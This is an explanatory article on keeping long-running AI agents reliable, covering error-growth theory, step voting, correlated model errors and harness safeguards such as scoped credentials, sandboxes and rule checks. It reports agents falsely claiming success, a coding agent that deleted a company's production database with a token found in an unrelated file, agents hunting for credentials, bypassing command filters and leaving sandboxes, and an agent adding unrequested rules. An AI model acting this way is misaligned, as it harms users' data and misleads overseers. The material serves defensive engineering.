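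Wang and colleagues describe a published run in which a team of agents called HyperAgent tried to fix a slider in a plotting library that blocked input to other controls. The testing agent ran a script that opened a window, but nobody operated the slider and the only output was a message about fonts. The agent nevertheless reported that the problem "has been resolved", though it ended its report by admitting that the output was "just an example". The planner then declared the fix tested and ended the task. MAST's labels for this run are disobeying a role and withholding information. A harness that accepted "tested" only with a link to a record of the completed test would have kept the task open.

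A model can invent a reference as easily as a fact, so the harness should attach the source or at least confirm that the cited result contains the stated value. Wang and colleagues also propose recording when each fact was observed and which conclusions depend on it. If the shop corrects an order record, the harness can then reopen any refund decision based on the old version.

Checking provenance does not catch the toaster error, because the $85 came from a real look-up of a real order, even though that order is the wrong source for this complaint.

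### Re-reading the environment before acting

The harness can make an agent check a belief against the current state of its environment before acting on it. Printing the current folder's name would have kept the agent from building its website in the wrong place. LongHorizon-Harness, a system that Wang and colleagues review, applies this idea throughout a run. It keeps the task state outside the model's context and updates it only with facts confirmed in the environment. The reported results show gains on command-line and desktop tasks.

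A second reading helps only if it could give a different answer. If the refund agent repeats the faulty look-up, it gets the toaster again. To find the kettle, it has to run a different query, such as one that lists the customer's orders. The environment also may not yet reflect recent events, as with the payments still in transit in Li's sandbox.

The agent must then act on the same value that it checked. Wang and colleagues express this as a requirement that what one control guarantees, together with what is known about the environment, must imply what the next control assumes. If the shop confirms a $60 refund and the model then writes a payment request for $65, the confirmation does not apply to the payment. The harness can prevent this by passing the confirmed amount directly to the payment component, so the model cannot rewrite it.

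### Rules for stopping a stalled run

A stall rule ends a run or hands it to a person when the agent repeats actions a set number of times, goes a period without progress, or uses up its budget. Such a rule could have cut short the 81 turns that one agent spent waiting for Alex Turner.

Agents rarely stop by themselves once a failing run can no longer recover. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, only 18% of failed runs ended soon after that point. In 24%, the agent kept trying to fix the wrong problem for a median of 21 more steps, and these runs accounted for 39% of all the steps wasted after recovery became impossible.

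The limit is hard to set. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones 12, so a limit of 5 steps would cut off nearly half the recoveries that would have succeeded. A stall rule also misses errors that cause no delay. The toaster refund takes the usual four steps, and an agent that falsely reports success appears to have finished. In 26% of the failed coding runs, the agent claimed success on invented evidence, usually once recovery had become impossible.

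Stopping a loop also doesn't necessarily fix its cause. Magentic-One's orchestrator already checks for loops, and an agent or tool flagged a problem in 41% of the Magentic-One runs that Wang and colleagues traced, but the replans that followed kept the false belief. A useful stall rule therefore has to do more than trigger a new plan. It might restart the work without the doubtful notes or pass the case to a staff member.

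### What theories of error growth assume

Two mathematical approaches promise more general guarantees about how errors spread, but each depends on an assumption that the errors described above often break.

*Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) measures how far each response in a chain of tool calls departs from the correct facts. This distortion, Δ, runs from 0 to 1, and the total over *T* calls is *D*(*T*). Fan, Tan and colleagues assume that the influence of one response on later ones shrinks by a factor *β* at each step, that each response directly affects at most *B* later queries, and that *βB* is below 1. The analysis covers one agent whose tools always give the same answer to the same request.

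The proof uses a martingale, a sequence of predictions in which the next value equals the current one on average. Here the sequence is the expected final distortion, updated after each response. Because no single response can change the prediction by more than a fixed amount, a standard inequality limits the total. With probability at least 1 − *η*,

*D*(*T*) − mean of *D*(*T*) < √(2*T*(1 + *C*)² ln(1/*η*)), where *C* = *α*/(1 − *βB*)

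and *α*, which is at most 1, measures how strongly one response can affect later ones.

Fan and colleagues conclude that errors cannot grow exponentially, but this holds for any agent, because each Δ is at most 1 and the total therefore cannot exceed *T*. Their theorem limits only the deviation from the mean, and the mean rose by about 0.5 per call in their tests of small models (7 to 8 billion parameters).

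The limit is also loose. For ten calls and 95% confidence, it allows a deviation of 7.7 above the mean even if responses don't influence one another (*C* = 0). The mean was about 5 and the maximum is 10, so the theorem rules out nothing at that length. With *β* = 0.7, *B* = 1 and *α* = 1, it rules out nothing until about 450 calls.

Fan and colleagues also recommend returning to an authoritative source about every nine steps, which is how long an error's influence takes to fall below 5% when *β* = 0.7. With *β* = 0.9, the same formula gives 29 steps, so following it would mean checking less often when errors are more persistent. The assumption that an error's influence fades is also doubtful for agents, since in 74 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues traced, the agents retained the error and used it again.

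*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) adapts density evolution, a method from the theory of error-correcting codes. The paper divides a task into many true-or-false claims. Some agents each judge one claim, and others check small groups of claims for consistency. An agent may abstain, a check may return nothing, and a message may be lost. Density evolution is used to calculate the share of claims left unresolved after each round of messages in a large, sparse network.

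In the simplest case, only the agents that judge claims can fail, and a check can settle a claim once all the others in its group are settled. Let each claim appear in *a* checks and each check cover *b* claims. If agents abstain with probability *ε*, the chance *x* that a message about a claim is still unresolved changes from one round to the next according to

*x*_new = *ε*(1 − (1 − *x*)^(*b*−1))^(*a*−1).

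The formula produces a sharp threshold. With three checks per claim and six claims per check, the network eventually resolves almost all claims if 40% of agents abstain, but if 45% abstain, about 32% of claims stay unresolved however many rounds it runs.

Unlike this simple check, a real test that requires every part to be correct confirms all the parts at once if it passes. If it fails, it identifies a faulty part only when all the others are already known to be correct. A team that wants to locate errors as well as detect them therefore needs overlapping tests of small groups of parts.

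The method assumes that every message that arrives is correct, so it suits proof checkers and test runners that sometimes time out. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik state that the theory does not cover confident mistakes or correlated failures. The $85 refund message arrives complete and on time, so the model would count it as resolved.

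## Repeating a step and voting on the result

A model that gets a step wrong on one call may get it right on the next, so the harness can run the same step several times and accept the most common answer. Researchers call this self-consistency when all the answers come from one model. Von Neumann's method similarly accepted the majority result from identical machines.

Suppose the refund agent misjudges whether a customer qualifies 5.5% of the time, and its mistakes on separate calls are independent. A majority of three calls is wrong only when at least two of them are, which has a probability of 3(0.055)² − 2(0.055)³, or 0.9%. With five calls, the probability falls to 0.15%. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik note that the error of a majority vote falls exponentially with the number of voters, provided that they err independently and each does at least slightly better than chance. The harness has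 to hold the vote before the agent acts, because repeating the decision is safe, but repeating the refund could pay the customer more than once.

### One step per call

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that votes on every step of a long task. The paper tests it on Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575 moves.

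For each move, the harness does the following:

1. It starts a fresh call that contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and asks for the next move and the position that results.
2. If the answer is too long or breaks the required format, the harness discards it and asks again. Meyerson and colleagues call this red-flagging.
3. Otherwise the answer gets one vote. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the new position match exactly.
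4. When one answer has *k* more votes than any other, the harness accepts it and passes the new position to the next step.

No call sees the history of the run, so the context stays the same size from the first move to the last.

### How large a lead the task needs

Suppose each call gives the right answer with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for voting. If the right answer wins after *n* wrong votes, it has *n* + *k* votes, and that sequence of votes has probability *p*ⁿ⁺ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ. Swapping right and wrong votes produces a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability *p*ⁿ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺ᵏ. The first is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever *n* is. The chance that the vote gets a step right is therefore

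*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ),

and the chance that it gets all *s* steps right is

(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

For the 20-disk puzzle, with one wrong answer per thousand calls, the formulas give these results:

| Lead *k* | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that the whole run is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | About 1 in a million | 35% |
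| 3 | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Each extra vote in the required lead divides the error rate per step by *p*/(1 − *p*), which is about 1,000 here. It therefore allows a run about 1,000 times as long with the same chance of success. Multiplying the length of the task only adds to the lead, so *k* grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. To reach an overall success rate *t*, the lead must be at least

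*k* = ln(*t*^(−1/*s*) − 1) / ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), rounded up.

With *t* = 95% and a million steps, a lead of 3 is enough at an error rate of 0.1%, 4 at 1%, and 8 at 10%. Each step needs about *k*/(2*p* − 1) usable answers on average, which is roughly 3 at an error rate of 0.1% and 10 at 10%. This number rises sharply as *p* approaches one half. At an error rate of 40%, the method needs a lead of 42 and about 210 answers per step.

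Voting on longer stretches of work is inefficient because whole sequences then have to match. Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula implies that, at one error per thousand steps, asking for 1,000 steps per call would nearly double the cost of the 20-disk run. Asking for 10,000 steps per call would multiply the cost by about 15,000, because almost every answer would contain an error.

### The million-step run

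Meyerson and colleagues first tested several models on random samples of steps and used the formulas to estimate the cost of a full run. The cheapest proprietary choice was gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning. It attempted the same 10,000 steps in two trials, and no step was wrong in both. They set the required vote lead at 3.

The full run completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, as the theory predicts. One perfect run cannot establish a success rate of 95% or more, but the pattern of votes over a million steps is good evidence that the model of voting fits this puzzle.

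Step 10,241 took 18 rounds, far more than any other. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in the published wrong answers the model read one list from the wrong end, taking disk 14 to be on top of a peg when disk 2 was. It then moved disk 13 onto that peg, which is illegal. The model wrote the new position in two different ways, so the exact-match rule split the votes for the same mistake between two candidates. The right answer eventually won, and later samples increased its lead.

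Red-flagging had little effect on the average error rate because long answers were rare, although those over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. It did more to reduce mistakes shared between votes on the same step. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two steps in the whole run. Meyerson and colleagues counted many more such steps when they allowed long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, and discarding those answers eliminated some of the extra cases. A model that goes wrong early in an answer tends to write too much or break the format, so length and formatting help identify bad votes before the harness counts them.

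### What the demonstration assumes

Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The prompt supplied a correct strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Meyerson and colleagues knew in advance what counted as a step and how many steps there would be. The entire state fits in a list of 20 numbers, so a fresh call can be given all the information it needs. The strategy allows one right move at each step, and a program can check whether two answers are identical. Voting also requires the right answer to be the most likely one at every step.

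The refund agent meets few of these conditions. The number of look-ups a request will need isn't known in advance, and a short note may leave out something that matters later. Two good emails to the same customer rarely match word for word, so the harness could take votes on the amount and the decision instead, and use one call to write the email.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether language models can execute a long plan, separately from whether they can devise one. In a preliminary extension, models also decided how to divide multiplication problems. The system repeatedly split each problem into two parts and voted on the splits, the partial answers and how to combine them. As *k* increased, gpt-4.1-mini reached 100% accuracy on five-digit by five-digit problems and 95% on six-digit ones. *Long-Horizon State Tracking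 in LLMs* (2026) applies self-consistency to individual arithmetic operations while a model computes an MD5 checksum, a kind of digital fingerprint, through a long chain of tool calls. Like the puzzle, both tasks have exact answers and fixed rules.

### Steps on which a model is usually wrong

A much shorter puzzle was enough to defeat step-by-step voting. In Checkers Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers start at opposite ends of a row with one empty cell between them, and swap sides by sliding and jumping. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the winning strategy and ran each method 50 times. These are the success rates for OpenAI's o4-mini:

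| Method | *n* = 11 (143 moves) | *n* = 12 (168 moves) | *n* = 13 (195 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step per call | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| One step per call, voting with a lead of 3 | 76% | 16% | 0% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% |

Most steps had almost no errors, but from *n* = 12 upwards o4-mini got a few steps wrong more than half the time. Its usual mistake was leaving out a checker while copying a long row of identical letters. Each disk in Towers of Hanoi has its own number, which makes this mistake less likely, and Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too.

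When *p*, the chance that a call is right, is below one half and the wrong answers agree, voting tends to select the wrong answer, and requiring a larger lead makes this worse. If each call is right 40% of the time, requiring a lead of 3 votes selects the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of 10 selects it only 1.7% of the time. One such step can ruin a run, so for a million-step run to succeed 95% of the time, steps on which the vote reliably picks the wrong answer must be rarer than about one in 20 million.

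Pushkin and Abbé's own method, LEAD, has the model predict hard steps from more than one starting position, because a step it usually gets wrong when it starts there can be easy when it starts one move earlier. LEAD first collects several one-step answers and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it. The harness discards predictions that contradict moves already made and chooses the current move by a vote among the rest.

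At *n* = 13, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary voting. The comparison left out MAKER's red-flagging. Pushkin and Abbé say it is unclear how much red-flagging could help with mistakes that a model makes consistently and confidently.

### A floor that more votes cannot lower

Even if most mistakes are random, a small share of common ones limits what voting can achieve. Anchan and Sen show this with a common-shock model. With probability *ρ*, a single draw determines the result of every call, so they are all right or all wrong together. Otherwise the calls err independently. If each call has an error rate of *ε*, a majority vote among *N* calls is wrong with probability

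*ρε* + (1 − *ρ*) × (the error rate of *N* independent votes).

The first term does not depend on *N*, so it stays the same no matter how many votes the harness collects. In this model, *ρ* is also the correlation between the errors of any two calls.

Anchan and Sen illustrate the formula with an error rate of 5.5% and a correlation of 0.12, which gives a floor of about 0.7%. The next table extends their example to different numbers of votes and to the 160-step refund queue, treated as one chain in which every step must be right.

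| Votes per step | Step error, independent calls | Step error, shared failures | Whole queue right, independent calls | Whole queue right, shared failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.87% | 1.4% | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.15% | 0.79% | 78% | 28% |
| 11 | 0.001% | 0.66% | 99.8% | 35% |
| No limit | 0% | 0.66% | 100% | 35% |

All calls fail together on only about one step in 150, but this is enough to keep the success rate at 35%. Going from five votes to eleven more than doubles the number of calls and raises the success rate only a little.

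A team cannot calculate the floor from the correlation alone. Anchan and Sen show that the same error rate and correlation are compatible with any floor from zero to 3.1%, depending on how failures cluster. To measure it, the team would have to sample individual steps many times and count the steps where most answers are wrong.

### Programs that people wrote separately

Drawing votes from systems that differ might avoid shared mistakes. Software engineers proposed this for ordinary programs in the 1970s under the name N-version programming. Several teams independently write a program from the same specification, all the versions run on each input, and the system accepts the majority output.

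Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have filtered out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

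Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight were wrong at once. Knight and Leveson had suspected this would happen, because people tend to make the same mistakes on the difficult parts of a problem, such as boundary cases.

Programs can fail together in this way even if their programmers have no contact. Suppose each program fails on 0.1% of inputs, but all the failures fall within a difficult 1% of inputs, where each program fails 10% of the time. Two programs then fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of inputs, or one in 10,000. If failures were spread evenly across inputs, they would fail together on one in a million.

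Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 69 programs written by coding agents from five vendors, 23 in each of three programming languages. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) compares the two sets of results. The table shows how many of the million inputs made at least two programs fail.

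| Programs | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (1986) | 127 | 1,255 |
| Agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| Agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs had lower error rates than the students', but their joint failures were 7 to 71 times the expected number. The counts were almost identical in the three languages, which suggests the mistakes came from the problem or its specification more than from the language. Both experiments used one specification, so the factors may be quite different for other software.

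Redundancy can still help when failures are correlated. Joint failures occurred on only about 4 inputs in 10,000 in the agents' programs, and a majority vote fails only if enough of the versions are wrong. Ron and colleagues note later work by Les Hatton showing that several versions can improve reliability in practice without being independent. However, the experiments rule out calculating the improvement by multiplying the individual failure rates.

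### How often different language models share mistakes

Language models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas choosing among the wrong options at random would have produced 33%. On the other, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

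Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more of their mistakes than other models did. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even after Kim, Garg and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. Better models make fewer mistakes, but another good model is more likely to repeat the ones that remain.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent votes a group of models is worth. Nine models labelled the same items, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula for *N* equally correlated voters gives

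*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent votes.

By the same formula, even an unlimited number of models with this correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent models. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the total. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one.

Average correlation only partly determines how well a vote can do. A vote cannot be right on a question that every model gets wrong, so the share of such questions limits the group's accuracy. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that groups of three or more models with identical pairwise correlations can have different limits. All 67 models in Chen's largest test missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times as many as a standard model based on pairwise correlations predicted.

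The answer format also mattered. When models chose from a list of options on 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model got each question right, but all the models were wrong on the same 10 questions when they had to write their own answers. Agents usually have to produce an answer instead of choosing one, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often models fail together. These counts are small, and an error in an answer key would also look like a mistake that every model shares.

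Each model's repeated answers can also agree and still be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined 46 science questions and found six that GPT-4.1 and all the Claude models tested got wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option, each model's repeated answers tended to agree on it. A harness that used agreement as a measure of confidence would have accepted these answers.

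### Whether to mix models

Adding a different model to a vote can make the result worse if that model is weaker, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. Chen tested every combination of three models from a pool of 15. On the harder of two question sets, the majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three models. Among models of similar accuracy, however, a vote on three answers from a mixed group was on average 2.7 points more accurate than a vote on three answers from the best single model. The advantage was smaller, and possibly due to chance, on a set of mathematics problems where the models' errors were more correlated.

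Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models that separates accuracy from correlation. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose a shop uses two models with error rates of 10% and 5%, and sends a case to staff whenever they disagree. If their errors were independent, both would accept a false claim 0.5% of the time, and disagreement would expose 90% of the better model's errors. If their errors had a correlation of 0.26, both would accept a false claim 2.2% of the time, and disagreement would expose only 56% of the better model's errors.

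Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, using a simple classifier to read each model's judgement from its internal activations. They found an average correlation of 0.26 between models from different families, compared with 0.36 within a family. Despite the lower correlation, the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families (8.9%) than for pairs from the same family (9.8%). With another type of classifier, pairs from different families shared slightly more mistakes than pairs from the same one. The overlap ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a team choosing a second model should measure its errors on the team's own cases instead of relying on who made it.

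Varying the prompt between calls can help when changing the model does not. Meyerson and colleagues suggest paraphrasing it so that one unlucky wording doesn't mislead every call. Paraphrasing cannot correct a wrong input, though. If the look-up tool wrongly returns the toaster order, every call may approve the $85 refund, whichever model is used.

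## Limiting the damage a wrong action can do

On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent, deleted the production database of PocketOS in nine seconds. PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, gives the version of Railway, the company that hosted the database.

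Voting and checks between components make wrong actions rarer but don't prevent all of them. The harm a wrong action does then depends on the safeguards between the agent and the data, and at PocketOS a safeguard was missing at every step.

| What happened | Missing barrier |
|---|---|
| During a routine task in a staging (test) environment, the agent met a credential mismatch and chose to fix it by deleting a storage volume | A rule or approval step for deletions that nobody had requested |
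| It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task | A sandbox that kept the file out of reach |
| PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole account | A credential limited to its purpose |
| The volume held production data | Separation of test from production |
| Railway's programming interface deleted the volume at once, although the same deletion in Railway's dashboard took effect only after 48 hours | A delay or a confirmation |
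| The volume's backups disappeared with it | Backups that the same command could not delete |

The two accounts differ on the token and the backups. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full power. Abdelwahab says Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but admits that the page for creating tokens did not make this choice obvious. Crane believed all recent backups were gone and restored a copy three months old. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also kept copies off-site, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware later reported that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full. In the meantime, customers had arrived to collect cars that the rental firms had no record of. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API.

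When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, the agent answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model writes such an explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

Later reports allege that agents deleted 48,000 files in September 2026 and a season of a Swedish television programme in October. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, 158 of them incidents with confirmed harm. The collection shows which safeguards failed, but it can't give a rate of accidents because people are more likely to report dramatic cases.

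### Why an instruction is not a barrier

PocketOS had given its agent safety rules. One of them, which the agent quoted afterwards, forbade destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Read literally, the rule did not cover deleting a volume through a hosting company's interface, because git is a version-control program.

Instructions also fail in cases they cover. Zhong and colleagues found 56 reports in which the model did not follow an explicit instruction. In 38 the model ignored the instruction, and in 28 the harness had dropped it from the context when shortening a long session (some reports involved both). A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it still couldn't follow one that was missing from its context.

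*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared a written rules file with a gate, an ordinary filter that blocked forbidden requests to a simulated service. Three coding agents were put in situations that encouraged breaking a rule, such as having a request refused when they could try an old route marked "do not use". With the gate in place, agents attempted a forbidden request in 3 of 45 runs without the rules file and 2 of 45 with it, and the gate blocked every attempt. In another 45 runs with a neutral file and no gate, forbidden requests reached the service 7 times.

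Because of a mistake in the script, no agent was tested on these services with the rules file but without the gate, so the experiment cannot show how many violations the file alone would have prevented. Another part of the experiment showed that agents can apply the same written rules differently. The file told agents to require idempotency keys on any operation that might be retried, and also to do exactly what each task asked. Three of the four agents tested on this part followed the task. The fourth, Codex CLI, added the keys to operations that the task had not mentioned, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.

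### Credentials, separate environments and sandboxes

The first barrier is the agent's credential. Under the principle of least privilege, each component gets only the access its job requires. The refund agent's credential might allow only refunds of up to $200 on existing orders, and expire when the run ends. The harness can hold the credential and add it to each request after the model has written the request, so that no token sits in the context or in a file. Railway's newer connection for agents similarly uses short-lived tokens, a fixed set of tools and access only to projects the user has picked.

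Keeping stray credentials away from an agent matters because agents look for them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. In Dhuri's experiment, one agent found and used a token in all five runs without the rules file. Dhuri later discovered that the test harness had left keys from four AI companies within every agent's reach, and that one run had printed them all.

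Least privilege can block legitimate work when the limits don't match the agent's tasks. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme version, in which agents in simulated workplaces could read records but not change them. The share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom workplace, where tasks rarely required a change, the share stayed at 75%. A team therefore has to work out which permissions its agent's tasks need before removing the rest.

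A separate test environment protects production data only if nothing in it can reach production. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes an agent that tried to change the structure of a production database. According to the log, agents' typical honest mistakes include believing that a shared resource is only for testing. Names such as "staging" don't prevent this mistake. The shop's test copy should have its own order database and payment credentials that cannot move real money.

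A sandbox limits the files, programs and network addresses that an agent's commands can reach. A filter only compares the text of a command with a list, so if it blocks the usual delete command, the agent can still delete the file with a line of Python. Zhong and colleagues attribute 52 reports to filters that checked a command's text instead of its effect. In 77 reports, a restriction applied only to the harness's own file tools, and general shell commands bypassed it.

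Zhong and colleagues found two weaknesses of sandboxes in 41 reports. First, sandboxes often block legitimate work, such as test suites and software builds. Some harnesses then offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, and users who see this offer often enough tend to switch the sandbox off. Second, a sandbox doesn't protect the files inside it. Only 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks involved harm outside the project folder, so confining an agent to that folder would have left most of them possible.

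Newer models still sometimes cross the boundary. In Anthropic's November 2026 tests, which used a deliberately weakened sandbox, models used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in about 3% of scenarios.

### Rules that the harness checks before each action

A credential can limit the refund agent to $200, but it can't express "more than $200 if the manager has approved". For such conditions the harness can check each call before running it. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for this, in which every rule has a trigger, one or more conditions and a response. In its notation, the shop's rule might be:

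```
rule @large_refund
trigger issue_refund
check
    amount_over_200
    !manager_approved
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

Suppose the model writes a call for a $340 refund:

1. The harness holds the call and finds that `issue_refund` triggers the rule.
2. It runs the two conditions, which are short ordinary programs. The exclamation mark means "not".
3. If both are true, the harness applies the response and asks a person to allow or stop the refund. If either is false, the refund goes ahead.

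The system could also respond by ending the run, carrying out a fixed alternative action, or asking the model to reconsider. The last option guarantees nothing, because the same model makes the decision again.

The condition `manager_approved` has to read a record that the model cannot write. Otherwise the agent could satisfy the rule by claiming the manager had agreed. Sankar and colleagues' system, LeanGuard, ties each approval to one exact action and accepts it only once, so approval for a $340 refund covers neither a $350 refund nor a second $340 refund.

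AgentSpec lets through any action that no rule mentions. LeanGuard does the opposite and allows a call only if

(at least one permission covers it) and (every requirement holds) and (no prohibition applies) and (every check ran without error).

With this formula, an unreadable order record blocks the refund, which engineers call failing closed. A check that fails open lets the action proceed when the check breaks. Failing open suits an action that is easy to correct, such as adding a note to an order, but not a payment.

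LeanGuard's rules can also depend on what the agent did earlier in the run, for example by requiring it to look up an order before changing it. The system records each call before sending it and can block a repeat while the outcome of the first is unknown. This addresses the case in Li's sandbox where agents paid twice because the first request was still in transit. Sankar and colleagues formally proved that LeanGuard applies its written policy correctly, though the proof can't show that the policy contains the right rules.

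### How much the rules prevent, and what they block by mistake

Wang, Poskitt and Sun gave a coding agent 25 kinds of risky instructions and wrote rules to catch each kind. The rules flagged 333 of 364 programs (91%), excluding two kinds for which the agent's code never contained the intended defect. Reviewers then judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless. The catch rate was high partly because the people who wrote the rules had descriptions of the risks. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote from a sample of cases caught 87% of the risky code in the remaining cases.

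The effect on legitimate work varies widely, as the next table shows. In the table, *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) and Sankar and colleagues both use the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench.

| Rules and setting | Tasks completed without rules | Tasks completed with rules |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, safe household tasks for a robot | 58.6% | 54.3% |
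| Reddy and colleagues, airline, GPT-4o mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Reddy and colleagues, airline, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Reddy and colleagues, eight retail tasks | 62.5% | 57.8% |
| LeanGuard, five Qwen models, refusals without a reason | 72.7% | 68.9% |
| LeanGuard, five Qwen models, refusals with a reason | 72.7% | 70.9% |

Blocking actions raised success on the airline tasks because the airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, including cancellations that the policy forbids. One forbidden cancellation leaves the database wrong and fails the task. If a rule rejects the cancellation first, the agent can still find a permitted solution. The rules also made GPT-4o mini succeed more consistently, raising its pass^5 from 8% to 26%. Its improvement on single attempts recurred in a second set of runs, but the GPT-5.2 result has no such replication.

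The retail tools already refused most forbidden requests, so extra rules could prevent little, and a bug in one extra rule blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted. The retail difference may be due to chance, but when a tool already enforces a rule, it makes sense to leave the rule there and not add a second check.

Reddy and colleagues also compared blocked actions with the benchmark's correct solutions. The rule on cancellations blocked 161 actions, all correctly, while the rule on baggage allowances blocked 42, only two of them correctly. Counting every blocked action as an accident prevented would therefore have overstated the baggage rule's benefit.

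LeanGuard's figures should be read with the same caution. Without LeanGuard, the Qwen models carried out at least 33 forbidden changes in 1,390 runs. With it, they carried out none in twice as many runs, but it blocked 1,702 calls. Many of these calls were malformed or addressed to tools the agent did not have, and would probably have done no damage.

An agent does not always find another way after an action is refused. GPT-4o mini failed one airline task in all five attempts because it kept running into the same rejection. When Sankar and colleagues' tests told the agent which rule it had broken, the share of refused actions that it later carried out properly, after meeting the missing requirement, rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Many of the blocked calls had skipped a step that the agent could have taken, such as asking the customer to confirm the change or looking up the record first.

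General-purpose rules appear to cause more false alarms than rules written for one policy. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test in which generic monitoring rules flagged about 70% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. Running time is not an obstacle, since *NOMOS* (2026), which converts a written policy into rules in advance, needed about 3 microseconds per decision. Using a language model for the same kind of check required 347 extra model calls over 250 simulated conversations, with no significant difference in task success.

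### Limits on totals

Refunds that are each within the rules can still add up to a large loss. With a $200 limit per refund, a faulty agent could pay out $8,000 over a queue of 40 requests. A spending limit for the whole run caps this loss.

The limit should be low enough to matter but rarely stop ordinary work. Suppose refunds average $60, typically vary by $40 (the standard deviation), and don't depend on one another. Forty refunds then average $2,400 in total, with a standard deviation of

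$40 × √40 ≈ $253.

A limit of $3,000 is 2.4 standard deviations above the average. It would interrupt fewer than 1% of normal runs and cut the largest possible loss from $8,000 to $3,000. In practice, refunds depend on one another, since a badly packed shipment can break many kettles at once. The limit would then stop the agent on a day of legitimate claims, but staff would probably want to know about so many claims anyway.

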